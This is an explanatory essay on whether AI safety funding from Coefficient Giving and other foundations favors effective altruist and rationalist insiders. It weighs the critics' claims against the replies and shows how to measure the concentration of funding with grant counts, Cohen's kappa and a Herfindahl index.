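# Does AI safety philanthropy favor a small insider network? How to judge the charge

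## Who funds AI safety and what is meant by an insider

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or how to test systems for dangerous abilities. Others work on laws, technical standards and agreements between countries. AI companies employ many of these people. Many of the rest work in nonprofits, in universities or alone, and depend on grants from a few foundations and wealthy donors. Critics charge that this money goes mainly to people who already know the funders, in two overlapping social circles centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. Defenders answer that those circles built the field, and that knowing an applicant gives funders evidence about them when research quality is hard to judge.

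Philanthropy paid for most of the early AI safety work outside companies because few others had a reason to. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, argues in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, because a company that makes AI more capable collects the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Governments often pay for research that markets neglect, but they came late to AI safety. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute only in 2023. When the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, as one of its managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF* (2026).

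The people who cared about AI safety early came largely from two circles, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford and partly around American charity evaluators such as GiveWell. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum on sound reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up AI development. Within a few years he came to believe that machines smarter than people could kill them, and the institute began working on that danger. LessWrong's readers so encountered the idea long before most computer scientists took it seriously, and effective altruists were looking for large problems that others neglected.

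Donors came to AI safety by the same routes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna came to it through GiveWell. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that their giving has since supported both AI safety and the effective altruism community itself. A donor who funds a movement's growth, and then funds a field that the movement helps to staff, will end up funding people they know whether or not anyone plays favorites.

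### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, with expected AI giving in 2026 about four times that of the next funder, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grant proposals. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of its money. Coefficient Giving has made AI safety grants since 2015.

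The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund": it collects applications and organizes their evaluation for donors, who then decide what to fund. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that Tallinn had funded. Tallinn remained its main donor until 2026, when Moskovitz joined as a second, so Moskovitz's fortune now funds both Coefficient and its best-known alternative. Andrew Critch, who established the fund with Tallinn's support, also co-founded BERI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organization. He worked as a research fellow at MIRI and holds a part-time post at an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley. These overlapping roles suggest how small and closely connected the field has been, but they don't show who decided what, because the fund leaves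 its recommendations to independent assessors whose membership changes.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, funded people at the start of their work. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. By design, it relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund took over much of its funding area with a full-time team.

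Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises large donors but also runs its own funds. Coefficient gave it early operating support. The OpenAI Foundation, a newer funder, is a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI. It announced that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its program on what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing of AI models and research on their safety. If this foundation favors people it knows, the insiders may be the company's alumni rather than members of a movement. Nobody can check this yet, because on November 1, 2026 Manifund found neither a published list of the foundation's AI resilience grants nor a way to apply to it for AI safety money.

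### How a grant comes about

Most of Coefficient's grants follow roughly the same procedure, which it has published. A staff member, the grant investigator, identifies a person or organization and arranges a conversation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff find most grantees directly and only occasionally run open calls, which are published requests for proposals. On an older page, Open Philanthropy said it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals.

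Knowing someone can matter most at this point, because an investigator cannot approach a person they have never heard of. They may learn of someone through a friend's recommendation, a chat at a conference or a widely read paper. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by a member of Coefficient's AI staff, describes three sources of grants: proposals, renewals for past grantees, and new organizations that staff create by spotting a gap and headhunting a founder to fill it. The AI teams had shifted toward headhunting and closed one open call to free up time for it.

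That shift was not necessarily a retreat into the network. A footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* attributes much of the success with headhunting to people found "outside our immediate networks". The footnote gives no numbers and comes from a recruiting post, which is not a neutral source, so I would not give it much weight. It is still a reason not to assume that staff already knew the people they chose.

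Some other funders are more open to applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications, and the Long-Term Future Fund let individuals apply at any time "without needing an introduction", which its managers hoped its successor would also do. But Longview mostly looks for grantees itself.

The next step is an investigation, which at Coefficient typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Familiarity can shorten it. An earlier version of the procedure, from Open Philanthropy, allowed for a week or less when staff knew the organization well. A renewal that is not much larger than the previous grant can also skip an early round of internal review. Fame can substitute for familiarity, though. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking described a $10 million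 grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, establish an institute. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

During the investigation, staff may ask others for their opinion. Open Philanthropy told applicants to one group of programs that it might send written questions, arrange a call or consult advisers with relevant expertise, and that by default it shared applications with a few outside advisers. An adviser who has worked with an applicant can report things, good or bad, that no proposal conveys. In the discussion under the recruiting post, a Coefficient grantmaker said they had specific information that counted against some organizations another funder had backed. A stranger has nobody to vouch for them, but may still fare better than a well-connected applicant with a poor reputation.

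The investigator writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks, usually without hearing from the applicant again. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Certain senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. Coefficient then sends its recommendation to Good Ventures or another partner for legal checks and formal approval, but more than 99.5 percent of grants that reach this stage receive their money. In practice, therefore, very few people make the decision, and the approver relies largely on the investigator's view of the applicant. An investigator who likes and trusts an applicant can unintentionally let that influence the write-up.

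Coefficient Giving publishes grants as the last step, usually within a few months, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. By then, knowing someone can no longer change the outcome, but outsiders have to rely on the published entry. In rare cases Coefficient doesn't publish a grant, for instance where publicity could endanger the grantee, and in mid-2025 it stopped writing a summary page for most grants. Some large grants are also missing from the database. As of November 2026, Manifund could not find what Coefficient calls its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. A list of grants also doesn't show who introduced whom.

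### Four kinds of tie

An insider is a person who had ties to EA or rationalist circles before the grant. The timing matters because grants also create ties. Grantees talk regularly with their grant investigator, meet other grantees and hire from the same pool of candidates, so almost anyone looks like an insider two years after their first award.

Shared belief is the loosest tie. Effective altruists use the term "value alignment" for how far someone shares the movement's aims and outlook. In its call for AI governance proposals, as copied on the grant-listing site Granted AI, Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grantmaking would likely improve their odds, but that many strong applicants would hold views quite different from its staff's. Knowing how a funder thinks is useful in any field, and a person can learn it from public essays without meeting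 anybody.

Past employment is easier to establish because staff pages and résumés record it, but using it to identify insiders is circular. Having worked at a community-affiliated organization is one thing that makes a person an insider, and an organization is community-affiliated if insiders founded it, lead it or make up most of its staff. Anyone who wants to count either has to choose a list of organizations first and defend it.

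In the Bay Area, people in AI safety can also know each other through shared offices and housing. Coefficient has an address in San Francisco, according to Idealist's *Coefficient Giving* listing. MIRI, BERI and the Center for Applied Rationality developed in Berkeley, as did Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven, and Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. High rents also made group houses common among young newcomers. A researcher can therefore meet a grantmaker at lunch or at home without applying for a grant.

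The Bay Area still attracts people who work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. In its 2026 call, the Foresight Institute, another grantmaker, strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in San Francisco, and people move there for the jobs, so a Bay Area address alone is poor evidence that someone belongs to either circle.

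Critics care most about friendships and romantic relationships, which are also the ties outsiders can least observe. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to communities that benefit from its grants. Investigators must disclose ties to family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, among others, where these overlap with their grantmaking. The list does not name housemates or people who share an office, though a catch-all for other interests could cover them.

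An invented applicant, Leila, shows how much it matters which tie defines an insider. She has a doctorate in computer security and lives in Toronto. She has never been to an EA event and thinks the talk of extinction is overblown. Two years ago she spent six months on contract at a Berkeley nonprofit full of effective altruists and rented a room in a house with four AI safety researchers. One housemate has since become a grant investigator at Coefficient, and the two still exchange messages a few times a year.

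| Rule for calling someone an insider | Leila |
|---|---|
| Shares the movement's outlook | Outsider |
| Has held a permanent job at a community-affiliated organization | Outsider |
| Has done any paid work for one | Insider |
| Shares an office or home with community members when applying | Outsider |
| Has ever done so | Insider |
| Is a close friend of someone at the funder | Arguable, and invisible to the public |
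| Meets any one of these rules | Insider |

Leila's circumstances are the same in every row. A critic who counts any tie and a defender who counts only permanent jobs could accurately report very different shares of the same thousand grants going to insiders.

The table also doesn't distinguish a tie to the community from a tie to the person who decides. If Leila applies to Coefficient and her old housemate handles the application, the connection could sway the result. Every rule about work and housing would make her just as much of an insider if she applied to the Transformative AI Fund, where in this example she knows nobody.

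## What the critics claim, put in a form that can be tested

The fullest version of the charge comes from inside effective altruism. In January 2023 about ten people in the movement, posting anonymously as ConcernedEAs, published *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Most of them studied existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or ruin its future, and most either had insecure, grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They had written most of the text before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, so the collapse left applicants with fewer sources of funding.

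The critique's argument about funding runs in steps from who holds the money to what applicants dare to write. Much of the critique is about other topics, such as reading lists and forum voting rules.

### From concentrated money to hidden dissent

The group argued that very few people control the money, above all at Open Philanthropy. Almost every EA organization had started or grown with its support, and many of the movement's other grantmakers drew a significant part of their budgets from it. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy turned down might therefore not get a fully independent second opinion from another funder.

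These few people are also close to one another and to the people they fund. According to the group, many of the most powerful figures in the movement were current or former friends, flatmates or romantic partners. Staff also moved between funders and grantees. Helen Toner, for example, worked in turn at GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University policy center that had received close to $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Six Open Philanthropy employees, about a tenth of its staff, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group also pointed to a former MIRI director who joined Open Philanthropy before it funded MIRI, and to Long-Term Future Fund grants to grantmakers' friends and housemates.

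ConcernedEAs thought that grantmakers often treated value alignment as a substitute for expertise. In practice, they wrote, the term meant accepting a package of views that included utilitarian ethics, a focus on the far future and a habit of putting probabilities on everything. A funder who treats agreement with these views as a sign of good judgment will tend to choose a beginner who shares them over an experienced researcher who finds them odd. In one footnote, they mention a young person trained in disaster risk reduction whom other effective altruists repeatedly urged to leave that field for AI alignment.

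Applicants notice all this and hide their disagreements. If a project could look like an attack on the movement's core beliefs, the safe choice is to drop it. Because funders know each other, a candid application to one might also hurt the applicant's chances with the rest. Prominent funders had publicly promised not to penalize dissent. ConcernedEAs thought the promise was sincere but that no applicant could rely on it, because few critical projects seemed to win funding and the grantmakers all seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions.

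The group accused neither Toner nor anyone else they named of malpractice, and they conceded that a movement built on social ties and personal trust has strengths. They praised Open Philanthropy for requiring less paperwork from researchers than ordinary science funders do. Their complaint was about structures, and they said they would need just as much oversight if they held the same jobs. Evidence that grantmakers are honest would therefore not refute the charge.

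Some steps are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Grants and career histories are largely public. But the group relied on private experience when they wrote that they had several times heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors were not value-aligned enough, and that experts had given up on the movement in exhaustion. They acknowledged that they could not cite sources for these claims, offered to share what detail they safely could, and suggested that doubters ask around. The case for concentration and closeness is therefore much stronger than the case for their alleged effects.

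### The Bay Area and the "inner circle"

In February 2023 another forum post listed technical alignment organizations that had received substantial funding in the previous two years. The poster observed that all of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and concluded that strong ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for funding and that living in the Bay Area was a must.

The list could not support that conclusion. A commenter who went through Open Philanthropy's published grants of $1 million or more for 2021 and 2022 pointed out that the poster had named only some of the recipients. A list made by picking out Bay Area organizations cannot show whether grants favor the Bay Area. The commenter also found that the Alignment Research Center had received just $265,000 and that Open Philanthropy had no public grant to Anthropic.

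The same commenter, who had spent time in Berkeley, offered a different explanation for the pattern. People who care about AI safety move there because others in the field already have, and they learn more and work faster as a result. They then share offices, parties and friends with grantmakers, and sometimes date them. On this account, people committed to the field are more likely both to move to Berkeley and to come to funders' attention, so Berkeley residents would be more likely to get grants even if no grantmaker cared where applicants lived. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how researchers of similar ability fared when they applied from elsewhere.

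*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, an anonymous post by an employee of an organization that relied on Open Philanthropy money, describes an "inner circle" of funders and grantees, mostly in the Bay Area, whose members can often ask for money without writing an application, sometimes after they have spent it. The author admitted that this was hard to prove. The main example was the Future Forum, an August 2022 conference that had supposedly gone into debt and needed a rescue. Its organizers replied under their own names that they had received three grants, the last approved on July 18, more than two weeks before the conference opened. The author retracted the claim.

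In a second example, the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, received $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy in December 2022, the month after the funder had paused most new commitments in that area. Both organizations had staff at Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley that had no application form at the time. A critic can fairly ask whether an organization across the country would have got the same exception. But the pause covered only "most" commitments, so exceptions were possible, and neither the timing nor the shared workspace shows who argued for this one or why.

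### Critics outside the movement

Outside critics have usually focused more on what the money does to a field or to politics than on how funders choose between applicants. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping communities have merged into one that sustains itself because its recruiting and its research reinforce each other. A student might find a forum, take career advice from an EA charity and win an essay prize before applying for a grant. By then the student would share the funder's vocabulary and many of its assumptions.

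If Ahmed and her colleagues are right, a field can become uniform without anyone favoring friends. Rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent that, which makes their account more troubling in one respect than a charge of cronyism. But they studied a culture and did not compare applicants, so their work cannot show that capable outsiders lost out.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was supporting the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI policy fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention toward distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Political opponents of AI regulation have since made the argument more bluntly. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, whose early investors included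 Tallinn and Moskovitz, of using fear to get rules that would suit it.

These complaints are about influence, and they could be right or wrong whether funders chose the best applicants or their friends. They still make the question about grants more important, because a closed circle that advises governments can do more damage than one that only writes papers.

### What the replies dispute

The replies to *Doing EA Better* did not split neatly between insiders and outsiders. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the large majority of it, especially its concerns about insularity, conflicts of interest and the overrating of value alignment. He was disappointed that so many commenters had dismissed it in sweeping terms.

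In a separate forum discussion, Steinhardt wrote that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund some academics who seemed like obvious choices, and he attributed this to a bias against academia. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of this view and disagreed with it. Because Steinhardt is able to judge the research, his account is better evidence that good outsiders are passed over than anything in the original critique. But he did not name the academics, and a funder can undervalue universities without favoring its friends.

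Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy with Alexander Berger, also replied that with so few people interested in effective altruism, it was not surprising that some prominent ones had been involved in several of its main organizations. Karnofsky accepted that heavy concentration of funding causes problems that more funders would reduce, but had not seen a promising alternative. On dissent, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy tried to judge applicants on their record and their proposal without penalizing them for their beliefs. The funder and its critics therefore agreed that the money was concentrated and the circle small, but disagreed about whether either fact distorted decisions.

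Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, made a similar concession. He called it broadly correct that a tightly knit group of people who see each other as allies led and influenced many EA organizations. But he thought the proposed reforms were mostly bad ideas, and that the critics had not engaged with the reasons the people in charge had rejected them. A central reason was that giving power to people who disagree with you makes an echo chamber less likely, but they may then spend your money on things you think are useless.

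The most detailed objection came from John Halstead, a researcher who had earlier published a critique of GiveWell. Halstead defended value alignment as a practical necessity, arguing that people work together more easily when they agree about goals and many facts, and that mixed teams had been much harder in Halstead's own experience. Another commenter reported getting little of use from a series of outside experts, who had not thought about the questions, and a great deal from one EA graduate student in the same area. The student may have understood the problem better, or may only have been familiar with how effective altruists describe it. ConcernedEAs also accepted that people need some shared beliefs to work together. The two sides still disagree about how much agreement a funder should require, and how much expertise it should give up to get it.

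### Five claims

People on both sides often argue about different claims because "AI safety money goes to insiders" can mean at least five things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Few recipients get most of the money | A handful of recipients take most of the total year after year | Many recipients share it, or the largest ones pass most of it on |
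| **2.** Most recipients are insiders | Insiders are a clear majority even under a narrow definition | Insiders are a minority even under a broad definition |
| **3.** Insiders win over equally good outsiders | Insiders have a higher acceptance rate among proposals that reviewers rate as equal without knowing who wrote them | Equally rated proposals do equally well |
| **4.** Personal ties sway decisions | Applicants' chances change when a friend joins the funder or withdraws from the decision | Decisions come out the same whether or not the friend takes part |
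| **5.** The result is worse research or silenced criticism | Rejected outsiders go on to do better work than funded insiders, or grantees withhold criticism to protect their funding | Funded work compares well with what rejected applicants produce, and open critics keep their funding |

Claim 1 is about the people who receive money. Nobody in the debate disputes that a few funders supply most of it, but that is a separate fact, because a single dominant funder could in principle support a thousand unconnected researchers. The number of recipients depends on whether one counts only those who receive grants directly or also the people they pay. A grant to a training program has one direct recipient but may end up paying 80 young researchers.

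Claim 2 depends on which ties count, as Leila's case showed. The evidence in *Doing EA Better* does not settle it. The six former employees of the Future of Humanity Institute worked for the funder, so they are evidence about the funder's staff, not about recipients. Toner's career shows that one person moved between the funder and recipients, but a few careers can't show what share of recipients had such ties. The result also depends on whether one counts grants or dollars, since a funder could make many small grants to newcomers and a few very large ones to old acquaintances.

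Testing claim 3 requires information about people who did not get money. This includes separate acceptance rates (grants made divided by applications received) for insiders and outsiders, and a measure of quality that does not depend on who the applicants know. Where funders search for grantees themselves, even a full record of applications would miss capable people whom nobody approached.

Critics are most tempted to treat a tie as proof of favoritism when they make claim 4. A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a decision, whether or not it does. If a grantmaker's friend wins a grant, the test is whether the same proposal from a stranger would have won. One commenter under *Why People Use Burner Accounts* said that the post discussed romance and funding but gave no case of a grantmaker writing a grant for a partner, and asked anyone who knew of one to share it. A lack of public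 cases is weak reassurance, because the public rarely learns who took part in a decision.

Claim 5 combines two harms. Research could suffer because funders overlook better people, and critics could fall silent, but either could happen without the other.

None of the five claims follows from the others. If nearly everyone who wanted to work on AI safety in 2016 was an effective altruist or a rationalist, claims 1 and 2 could be true of that year's grants even if no outsider was passed over. Claim 3 could be true and claim 4 false if reviewers knew none of the applicants but still preferred proposals that sounded like their own thinking. Sociologists call this tendency to choose people like oneself homophily. Claim 4 could be true without any loss of quality if the friends who got grants were the best researchers available.

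The critics stress different parts of the list, so answering one does not answer the others. ConcernedEAs cared most about claim 5 and cited ties between funders and grantees mainly to explain it. The poster who complained about the Bay Area asserted claims 2 to 4, while Ahmed and her colleagues' argument concerns claim 2 and the quality of research. Karnofsky's point about the small number of interested people is a good reply to anyone who infers favoritism from claim 2, but it does not address the fear of speaking out.

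### Do critics keep quiet?

The second half of claim 5 is unusual because fear leaves so little evidence. If an applicant drops a project or deletes a paragraph, nobody else sees it. Halstead pressed this point in the replies by asking which major critiques, apart from one well-known paper, had appeared under a pseudonym, and which critics had suffered serious consequences. Halstead and a co-author had argued that most of the money effective altruists had spent was used far from optimally, and people had rewarded Halstead because they found the arguments good.

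ConcernedEAs answered that a chilling effect would itself explain why there were so few examples. It would, but the shortage is not evidence of a chilling effect, because we would also expect few examples if nobody was afraid. The question has to be judged by what people have reported.

The best-documented case is the paper that Halstead set aside, *Democratising Risk*, in which Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized a common EA approach to existential risk under their own names. According to ConcernedEAs, several senior people in the field tried to stop it, largely because they feared offending powerful funders, and the paper went through 27 revisions to make its tone conciliatory enough. Cremer and Kemp reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over it. In this account, the pressure came from colleagues and no funder asked for it, which suggests that grantees can suppress criticism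 without the funder wanting or knowing about it.

One commenter agreed with ConcernedEAs that grantmakers should separate skill from value alignment, but said they had kept this view private until then for fear of losing access to EA funding and spaces. They had recently heard someone who controlled funding call a researcher "A-Tier" while admitting they didn't know what the researcher worked on. By contrast, a lawyer who favored moderate reform said they could speak freely because the only thing of value they had ever accepted from the movement was a free book. Two comments are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that people speak more freely when their income comes from elsewhere.

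*Why People Use Burner Accounts* explains how such fear can persist without any retaliation. Its author put the chance that Open Philanthropy kept a blacklist at between 1 and 20 percent, and thought that was enough reason to stay silent. If someone earning $100,000 a year sees a 5 percent chance that a critical post will cost them a year's pay, the expected loss is $5,000. Any benefit from the post is spread over the whole field, so the critic's own share is close to nothing. A sensible person may therefore keep quiet about a funder that has never punished anyone. A promise of tolerance helps only if it reduces the perceived risk almost to zero.

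By this reasoning, researchers are also more likely to stay silent when funding is concentrated. If five independent funders support a field, a researcher who offends one can still apply to the other four. If one funder dominates, offending it could end a career, so the same small suspicion that a funder punishes critics discourages criticism more.

The comments on *Doing EA Better* include a public example of discouragement, though not of retaliation. Shlegeris told another commenter that the forum would be better without that person's critical writing, and that it was fair to say true things that discouraged people from writing such posts. A third participant objected that such a remark from an influential person would drive others to anonymous accounts. Shlegeris replied that judging writing was different from judging its author, and that people in the movement worried too much about being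 judged and underestimated how forgiving others were. Most of Shlegeris's colleagues may well be that forgiving, but a newcomer who depends on their goodwill has no easy way to find out.

Anonymity protects critics, but it weakens their evidence. Readers can't tell how many separate people are behind a set of accounts or what grudges they hold, and rumors about identifiable people circulate while nobody is accountable for them. The false claim about the Future Forum was disproved only because it concerned a named event with dated paperwork. Anonymity also moves discussion out of public view. When a reader who hinted at some influence in the movement asked ConcernedEAs what they wanted done the next day, the group answered by private message to protect both sides.

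The testimony shows that fear of losing funding has kept some people quiet, but not how many, or whether Open Philanthropy ever punished anyone for criticism. Researchers in other fields are also reluctant to criticize their funders, so AI safety is best compared with fields where funding is less concentrated. An anonymous survey of grantees and rejected applicants could measure how often people hold back and why. To test for retaliation, a funder could compare renewal rates for grantees who had publicly criticized it with those of similar grantees who had not. Outsiders could attempt the same comparison using published grants, but they would not know which critics had applied for renewal.

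## Counting how much of the money goes to community organizations

Anyone with a list of grants can check two of the five claims: that a few recipients get most of the money, and that most recipients are insiders. Neither check requires data on rejected applicants, which funders rarely publish. But the result depends heavily on choices the counter makes before looking at any grants, so a count is useful only if the counter states those choices and shows how different ones would change the result.

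### Setting up a count

The choice of years matters more here than in most fields because spending has grown so fast. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants from 2017 to about 2024 totaled roughly $336 million. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. A dollar count covering all years will therefore mostly reflect 2026, while one that stops in 2022 will describe a much smaller field.

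Whoever does the count then needs a database and a dated copy of it. Coefficient lists grants on its funds' web pages. Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026, combines records from more than 800 funders and covers over 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. Both keep changing, so two careful people could get different answers by downloading the same list two weeks apart. In the two weeks before October 1, 2026, the 2025 total on one Coefficient fund's page fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

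Counting dollars and counting grants can lead to opposite conclusions. By November 1, 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million, less than the single grant Coefficient made to start Jacob Tsimerman's institute. If BlueDot's grants are combined with Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, the new alignment research organization, BlueDot's recipients have 99.9 percent of the grants and about 5 percent of the money. A critic would tend to cite the dollars and a defender the grants. A count should report both, because dollars show whose work the money supports, while the number of grants is a better guide to how many people got a chance.

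Multi-year grants are a smaller complication. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. The two grants look about equal if each is counted in full when Coefficient approves it, but spreading them over their terms gives Redwood about $35 million a year and Epoch about $23 million.

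The next step is a coding rule for deciding which organizations are community-affiliated. The rule has to list the community's core organizations; otherwise it repeats the circularity of defining insiders by their employers. The rule below has two versions.

- **Narrow:** before the grant, a founder or the current head had worked for an organization that exists to promote effective altruism or rationality. The list is the Centre for Effective Altruism and its funds, local EA groups, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone Infrastructure and, because of its part in starting the rationalist community, MIRI.
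- **Wide:** the narrow rule, plus organizations that began inside or received early money through groups closely tied to the movement, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group Rethink Priorities and the charity AI Safety Support. It also covers anything that started with money from a community regranting program, in which chosen individuals get a budget to give away on their own judgment.

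Neither version treats an earlier grant from Coefficient as a tie. If it did, every organization would become an insider at its first renewal.

Two people should then code the same grants separately, without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they code 100 grants. Both say "insider" for 50 and "outsider" for 35, and they disagree on 15. Their raw agreement is 85 percent, but some of that is luck. If one coder says "insider" 60 times and the other 55 times, they would agree on about 51 grants even if each handed out labels at random (0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

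κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

The coders achieved about 69 percent of the possible agreement beyond what chance would produce. That is decent, but the 15 disputed grants are worth publishing too, because if they include the largest ones, the share of dollars going to community organizations could still vary widely depending on how those grants are classified.

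### How concentrated the funders are

The concentration index, also known as the Herfindahl index, sums up a list of shares in one number. Divide each funder's giving by the total, square each share and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one funder gives everything, and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. So 1/H is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

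Manifund lists 2025 giving for eight funders. Besides those already introduced, they include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps; and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

| Funder | 2025 giving ($ millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.522 |
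| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | under 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **100%** | **0.541** |

An index of 0.541 is equivalent to 1.85 equal funders, so the field was more concentrated than if two foundations had each given half the money. Almost all of the index comes from Coefficient's row, so errors in the smaller rows hardly affect it.

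An error in Coefficient's row could matter, and its $409 million is probably too high for AI safety in one respect. It includes $85 million from a general fund for global catastrophic risks, which can also pay for work on other dangers, along with $324.3 million from a fund for AI. The conclusion holds with either of two lower figures. Leaving out the general fund entirely lowers Coefficient's share to 67 percent and the index to 0.48, equivalent to just over two equal funders. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding gives 69 percent and 0.50.

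The table also counts some money twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund's platform in 2025, and that amount appears in both rows. The table leaves out money from Astralis, a foundation with British and Swedish arms that supports safety work in Europe and Asia, because it has no 2025 figure. Astralis gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave out about $20 million of that in 2025, Coefficient's share would drop to about 70 percent.

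The table leaves out governments and the safety teams that AI companies fund themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million alignment research program and has announced its first 60 awards. The program's backers also include philanthropic funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft. It should be included when counting the places where a researcher can ask for money, but not when judging philanthropy.

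Concentration among funders seems to be falling. Manifund expects 13 funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with Coefficient supplying $1 billion, or 54 percent. The index would then be 0.33, equivalent to about three equal funders. But $250 million of the total is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, and without it the index would be 0.42. So about two-fifths of the fall in the index from 2025 depends on a new funder whose grants outsiders can't yet inspect.

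Counting donors instead of institutions makes 2026 look slightly more concentrated. Dustin Moskovitz is putting $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Jaan Tallinn is putting in $34 million. If we add Moskovitz's $29 million to Coefficient's budget and treat the total as money from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple's share is about 56 percent. The index by donor shows whose fortune the field depends on, while the index by institution is a better guide to how many separate offices might fund an applicant.

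Even a single office contains several decision-makers, though. By Manifund's count, 43 of the people who work on grants at Coefficient are on AI-focused teams. They can disagree, and an index that treats them as one funder doesn't show that. Each also has unusual power. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, about as much as Macroscopic gave to AI safety in 2025 and 25 times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave that year.

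### What the public database leaves out

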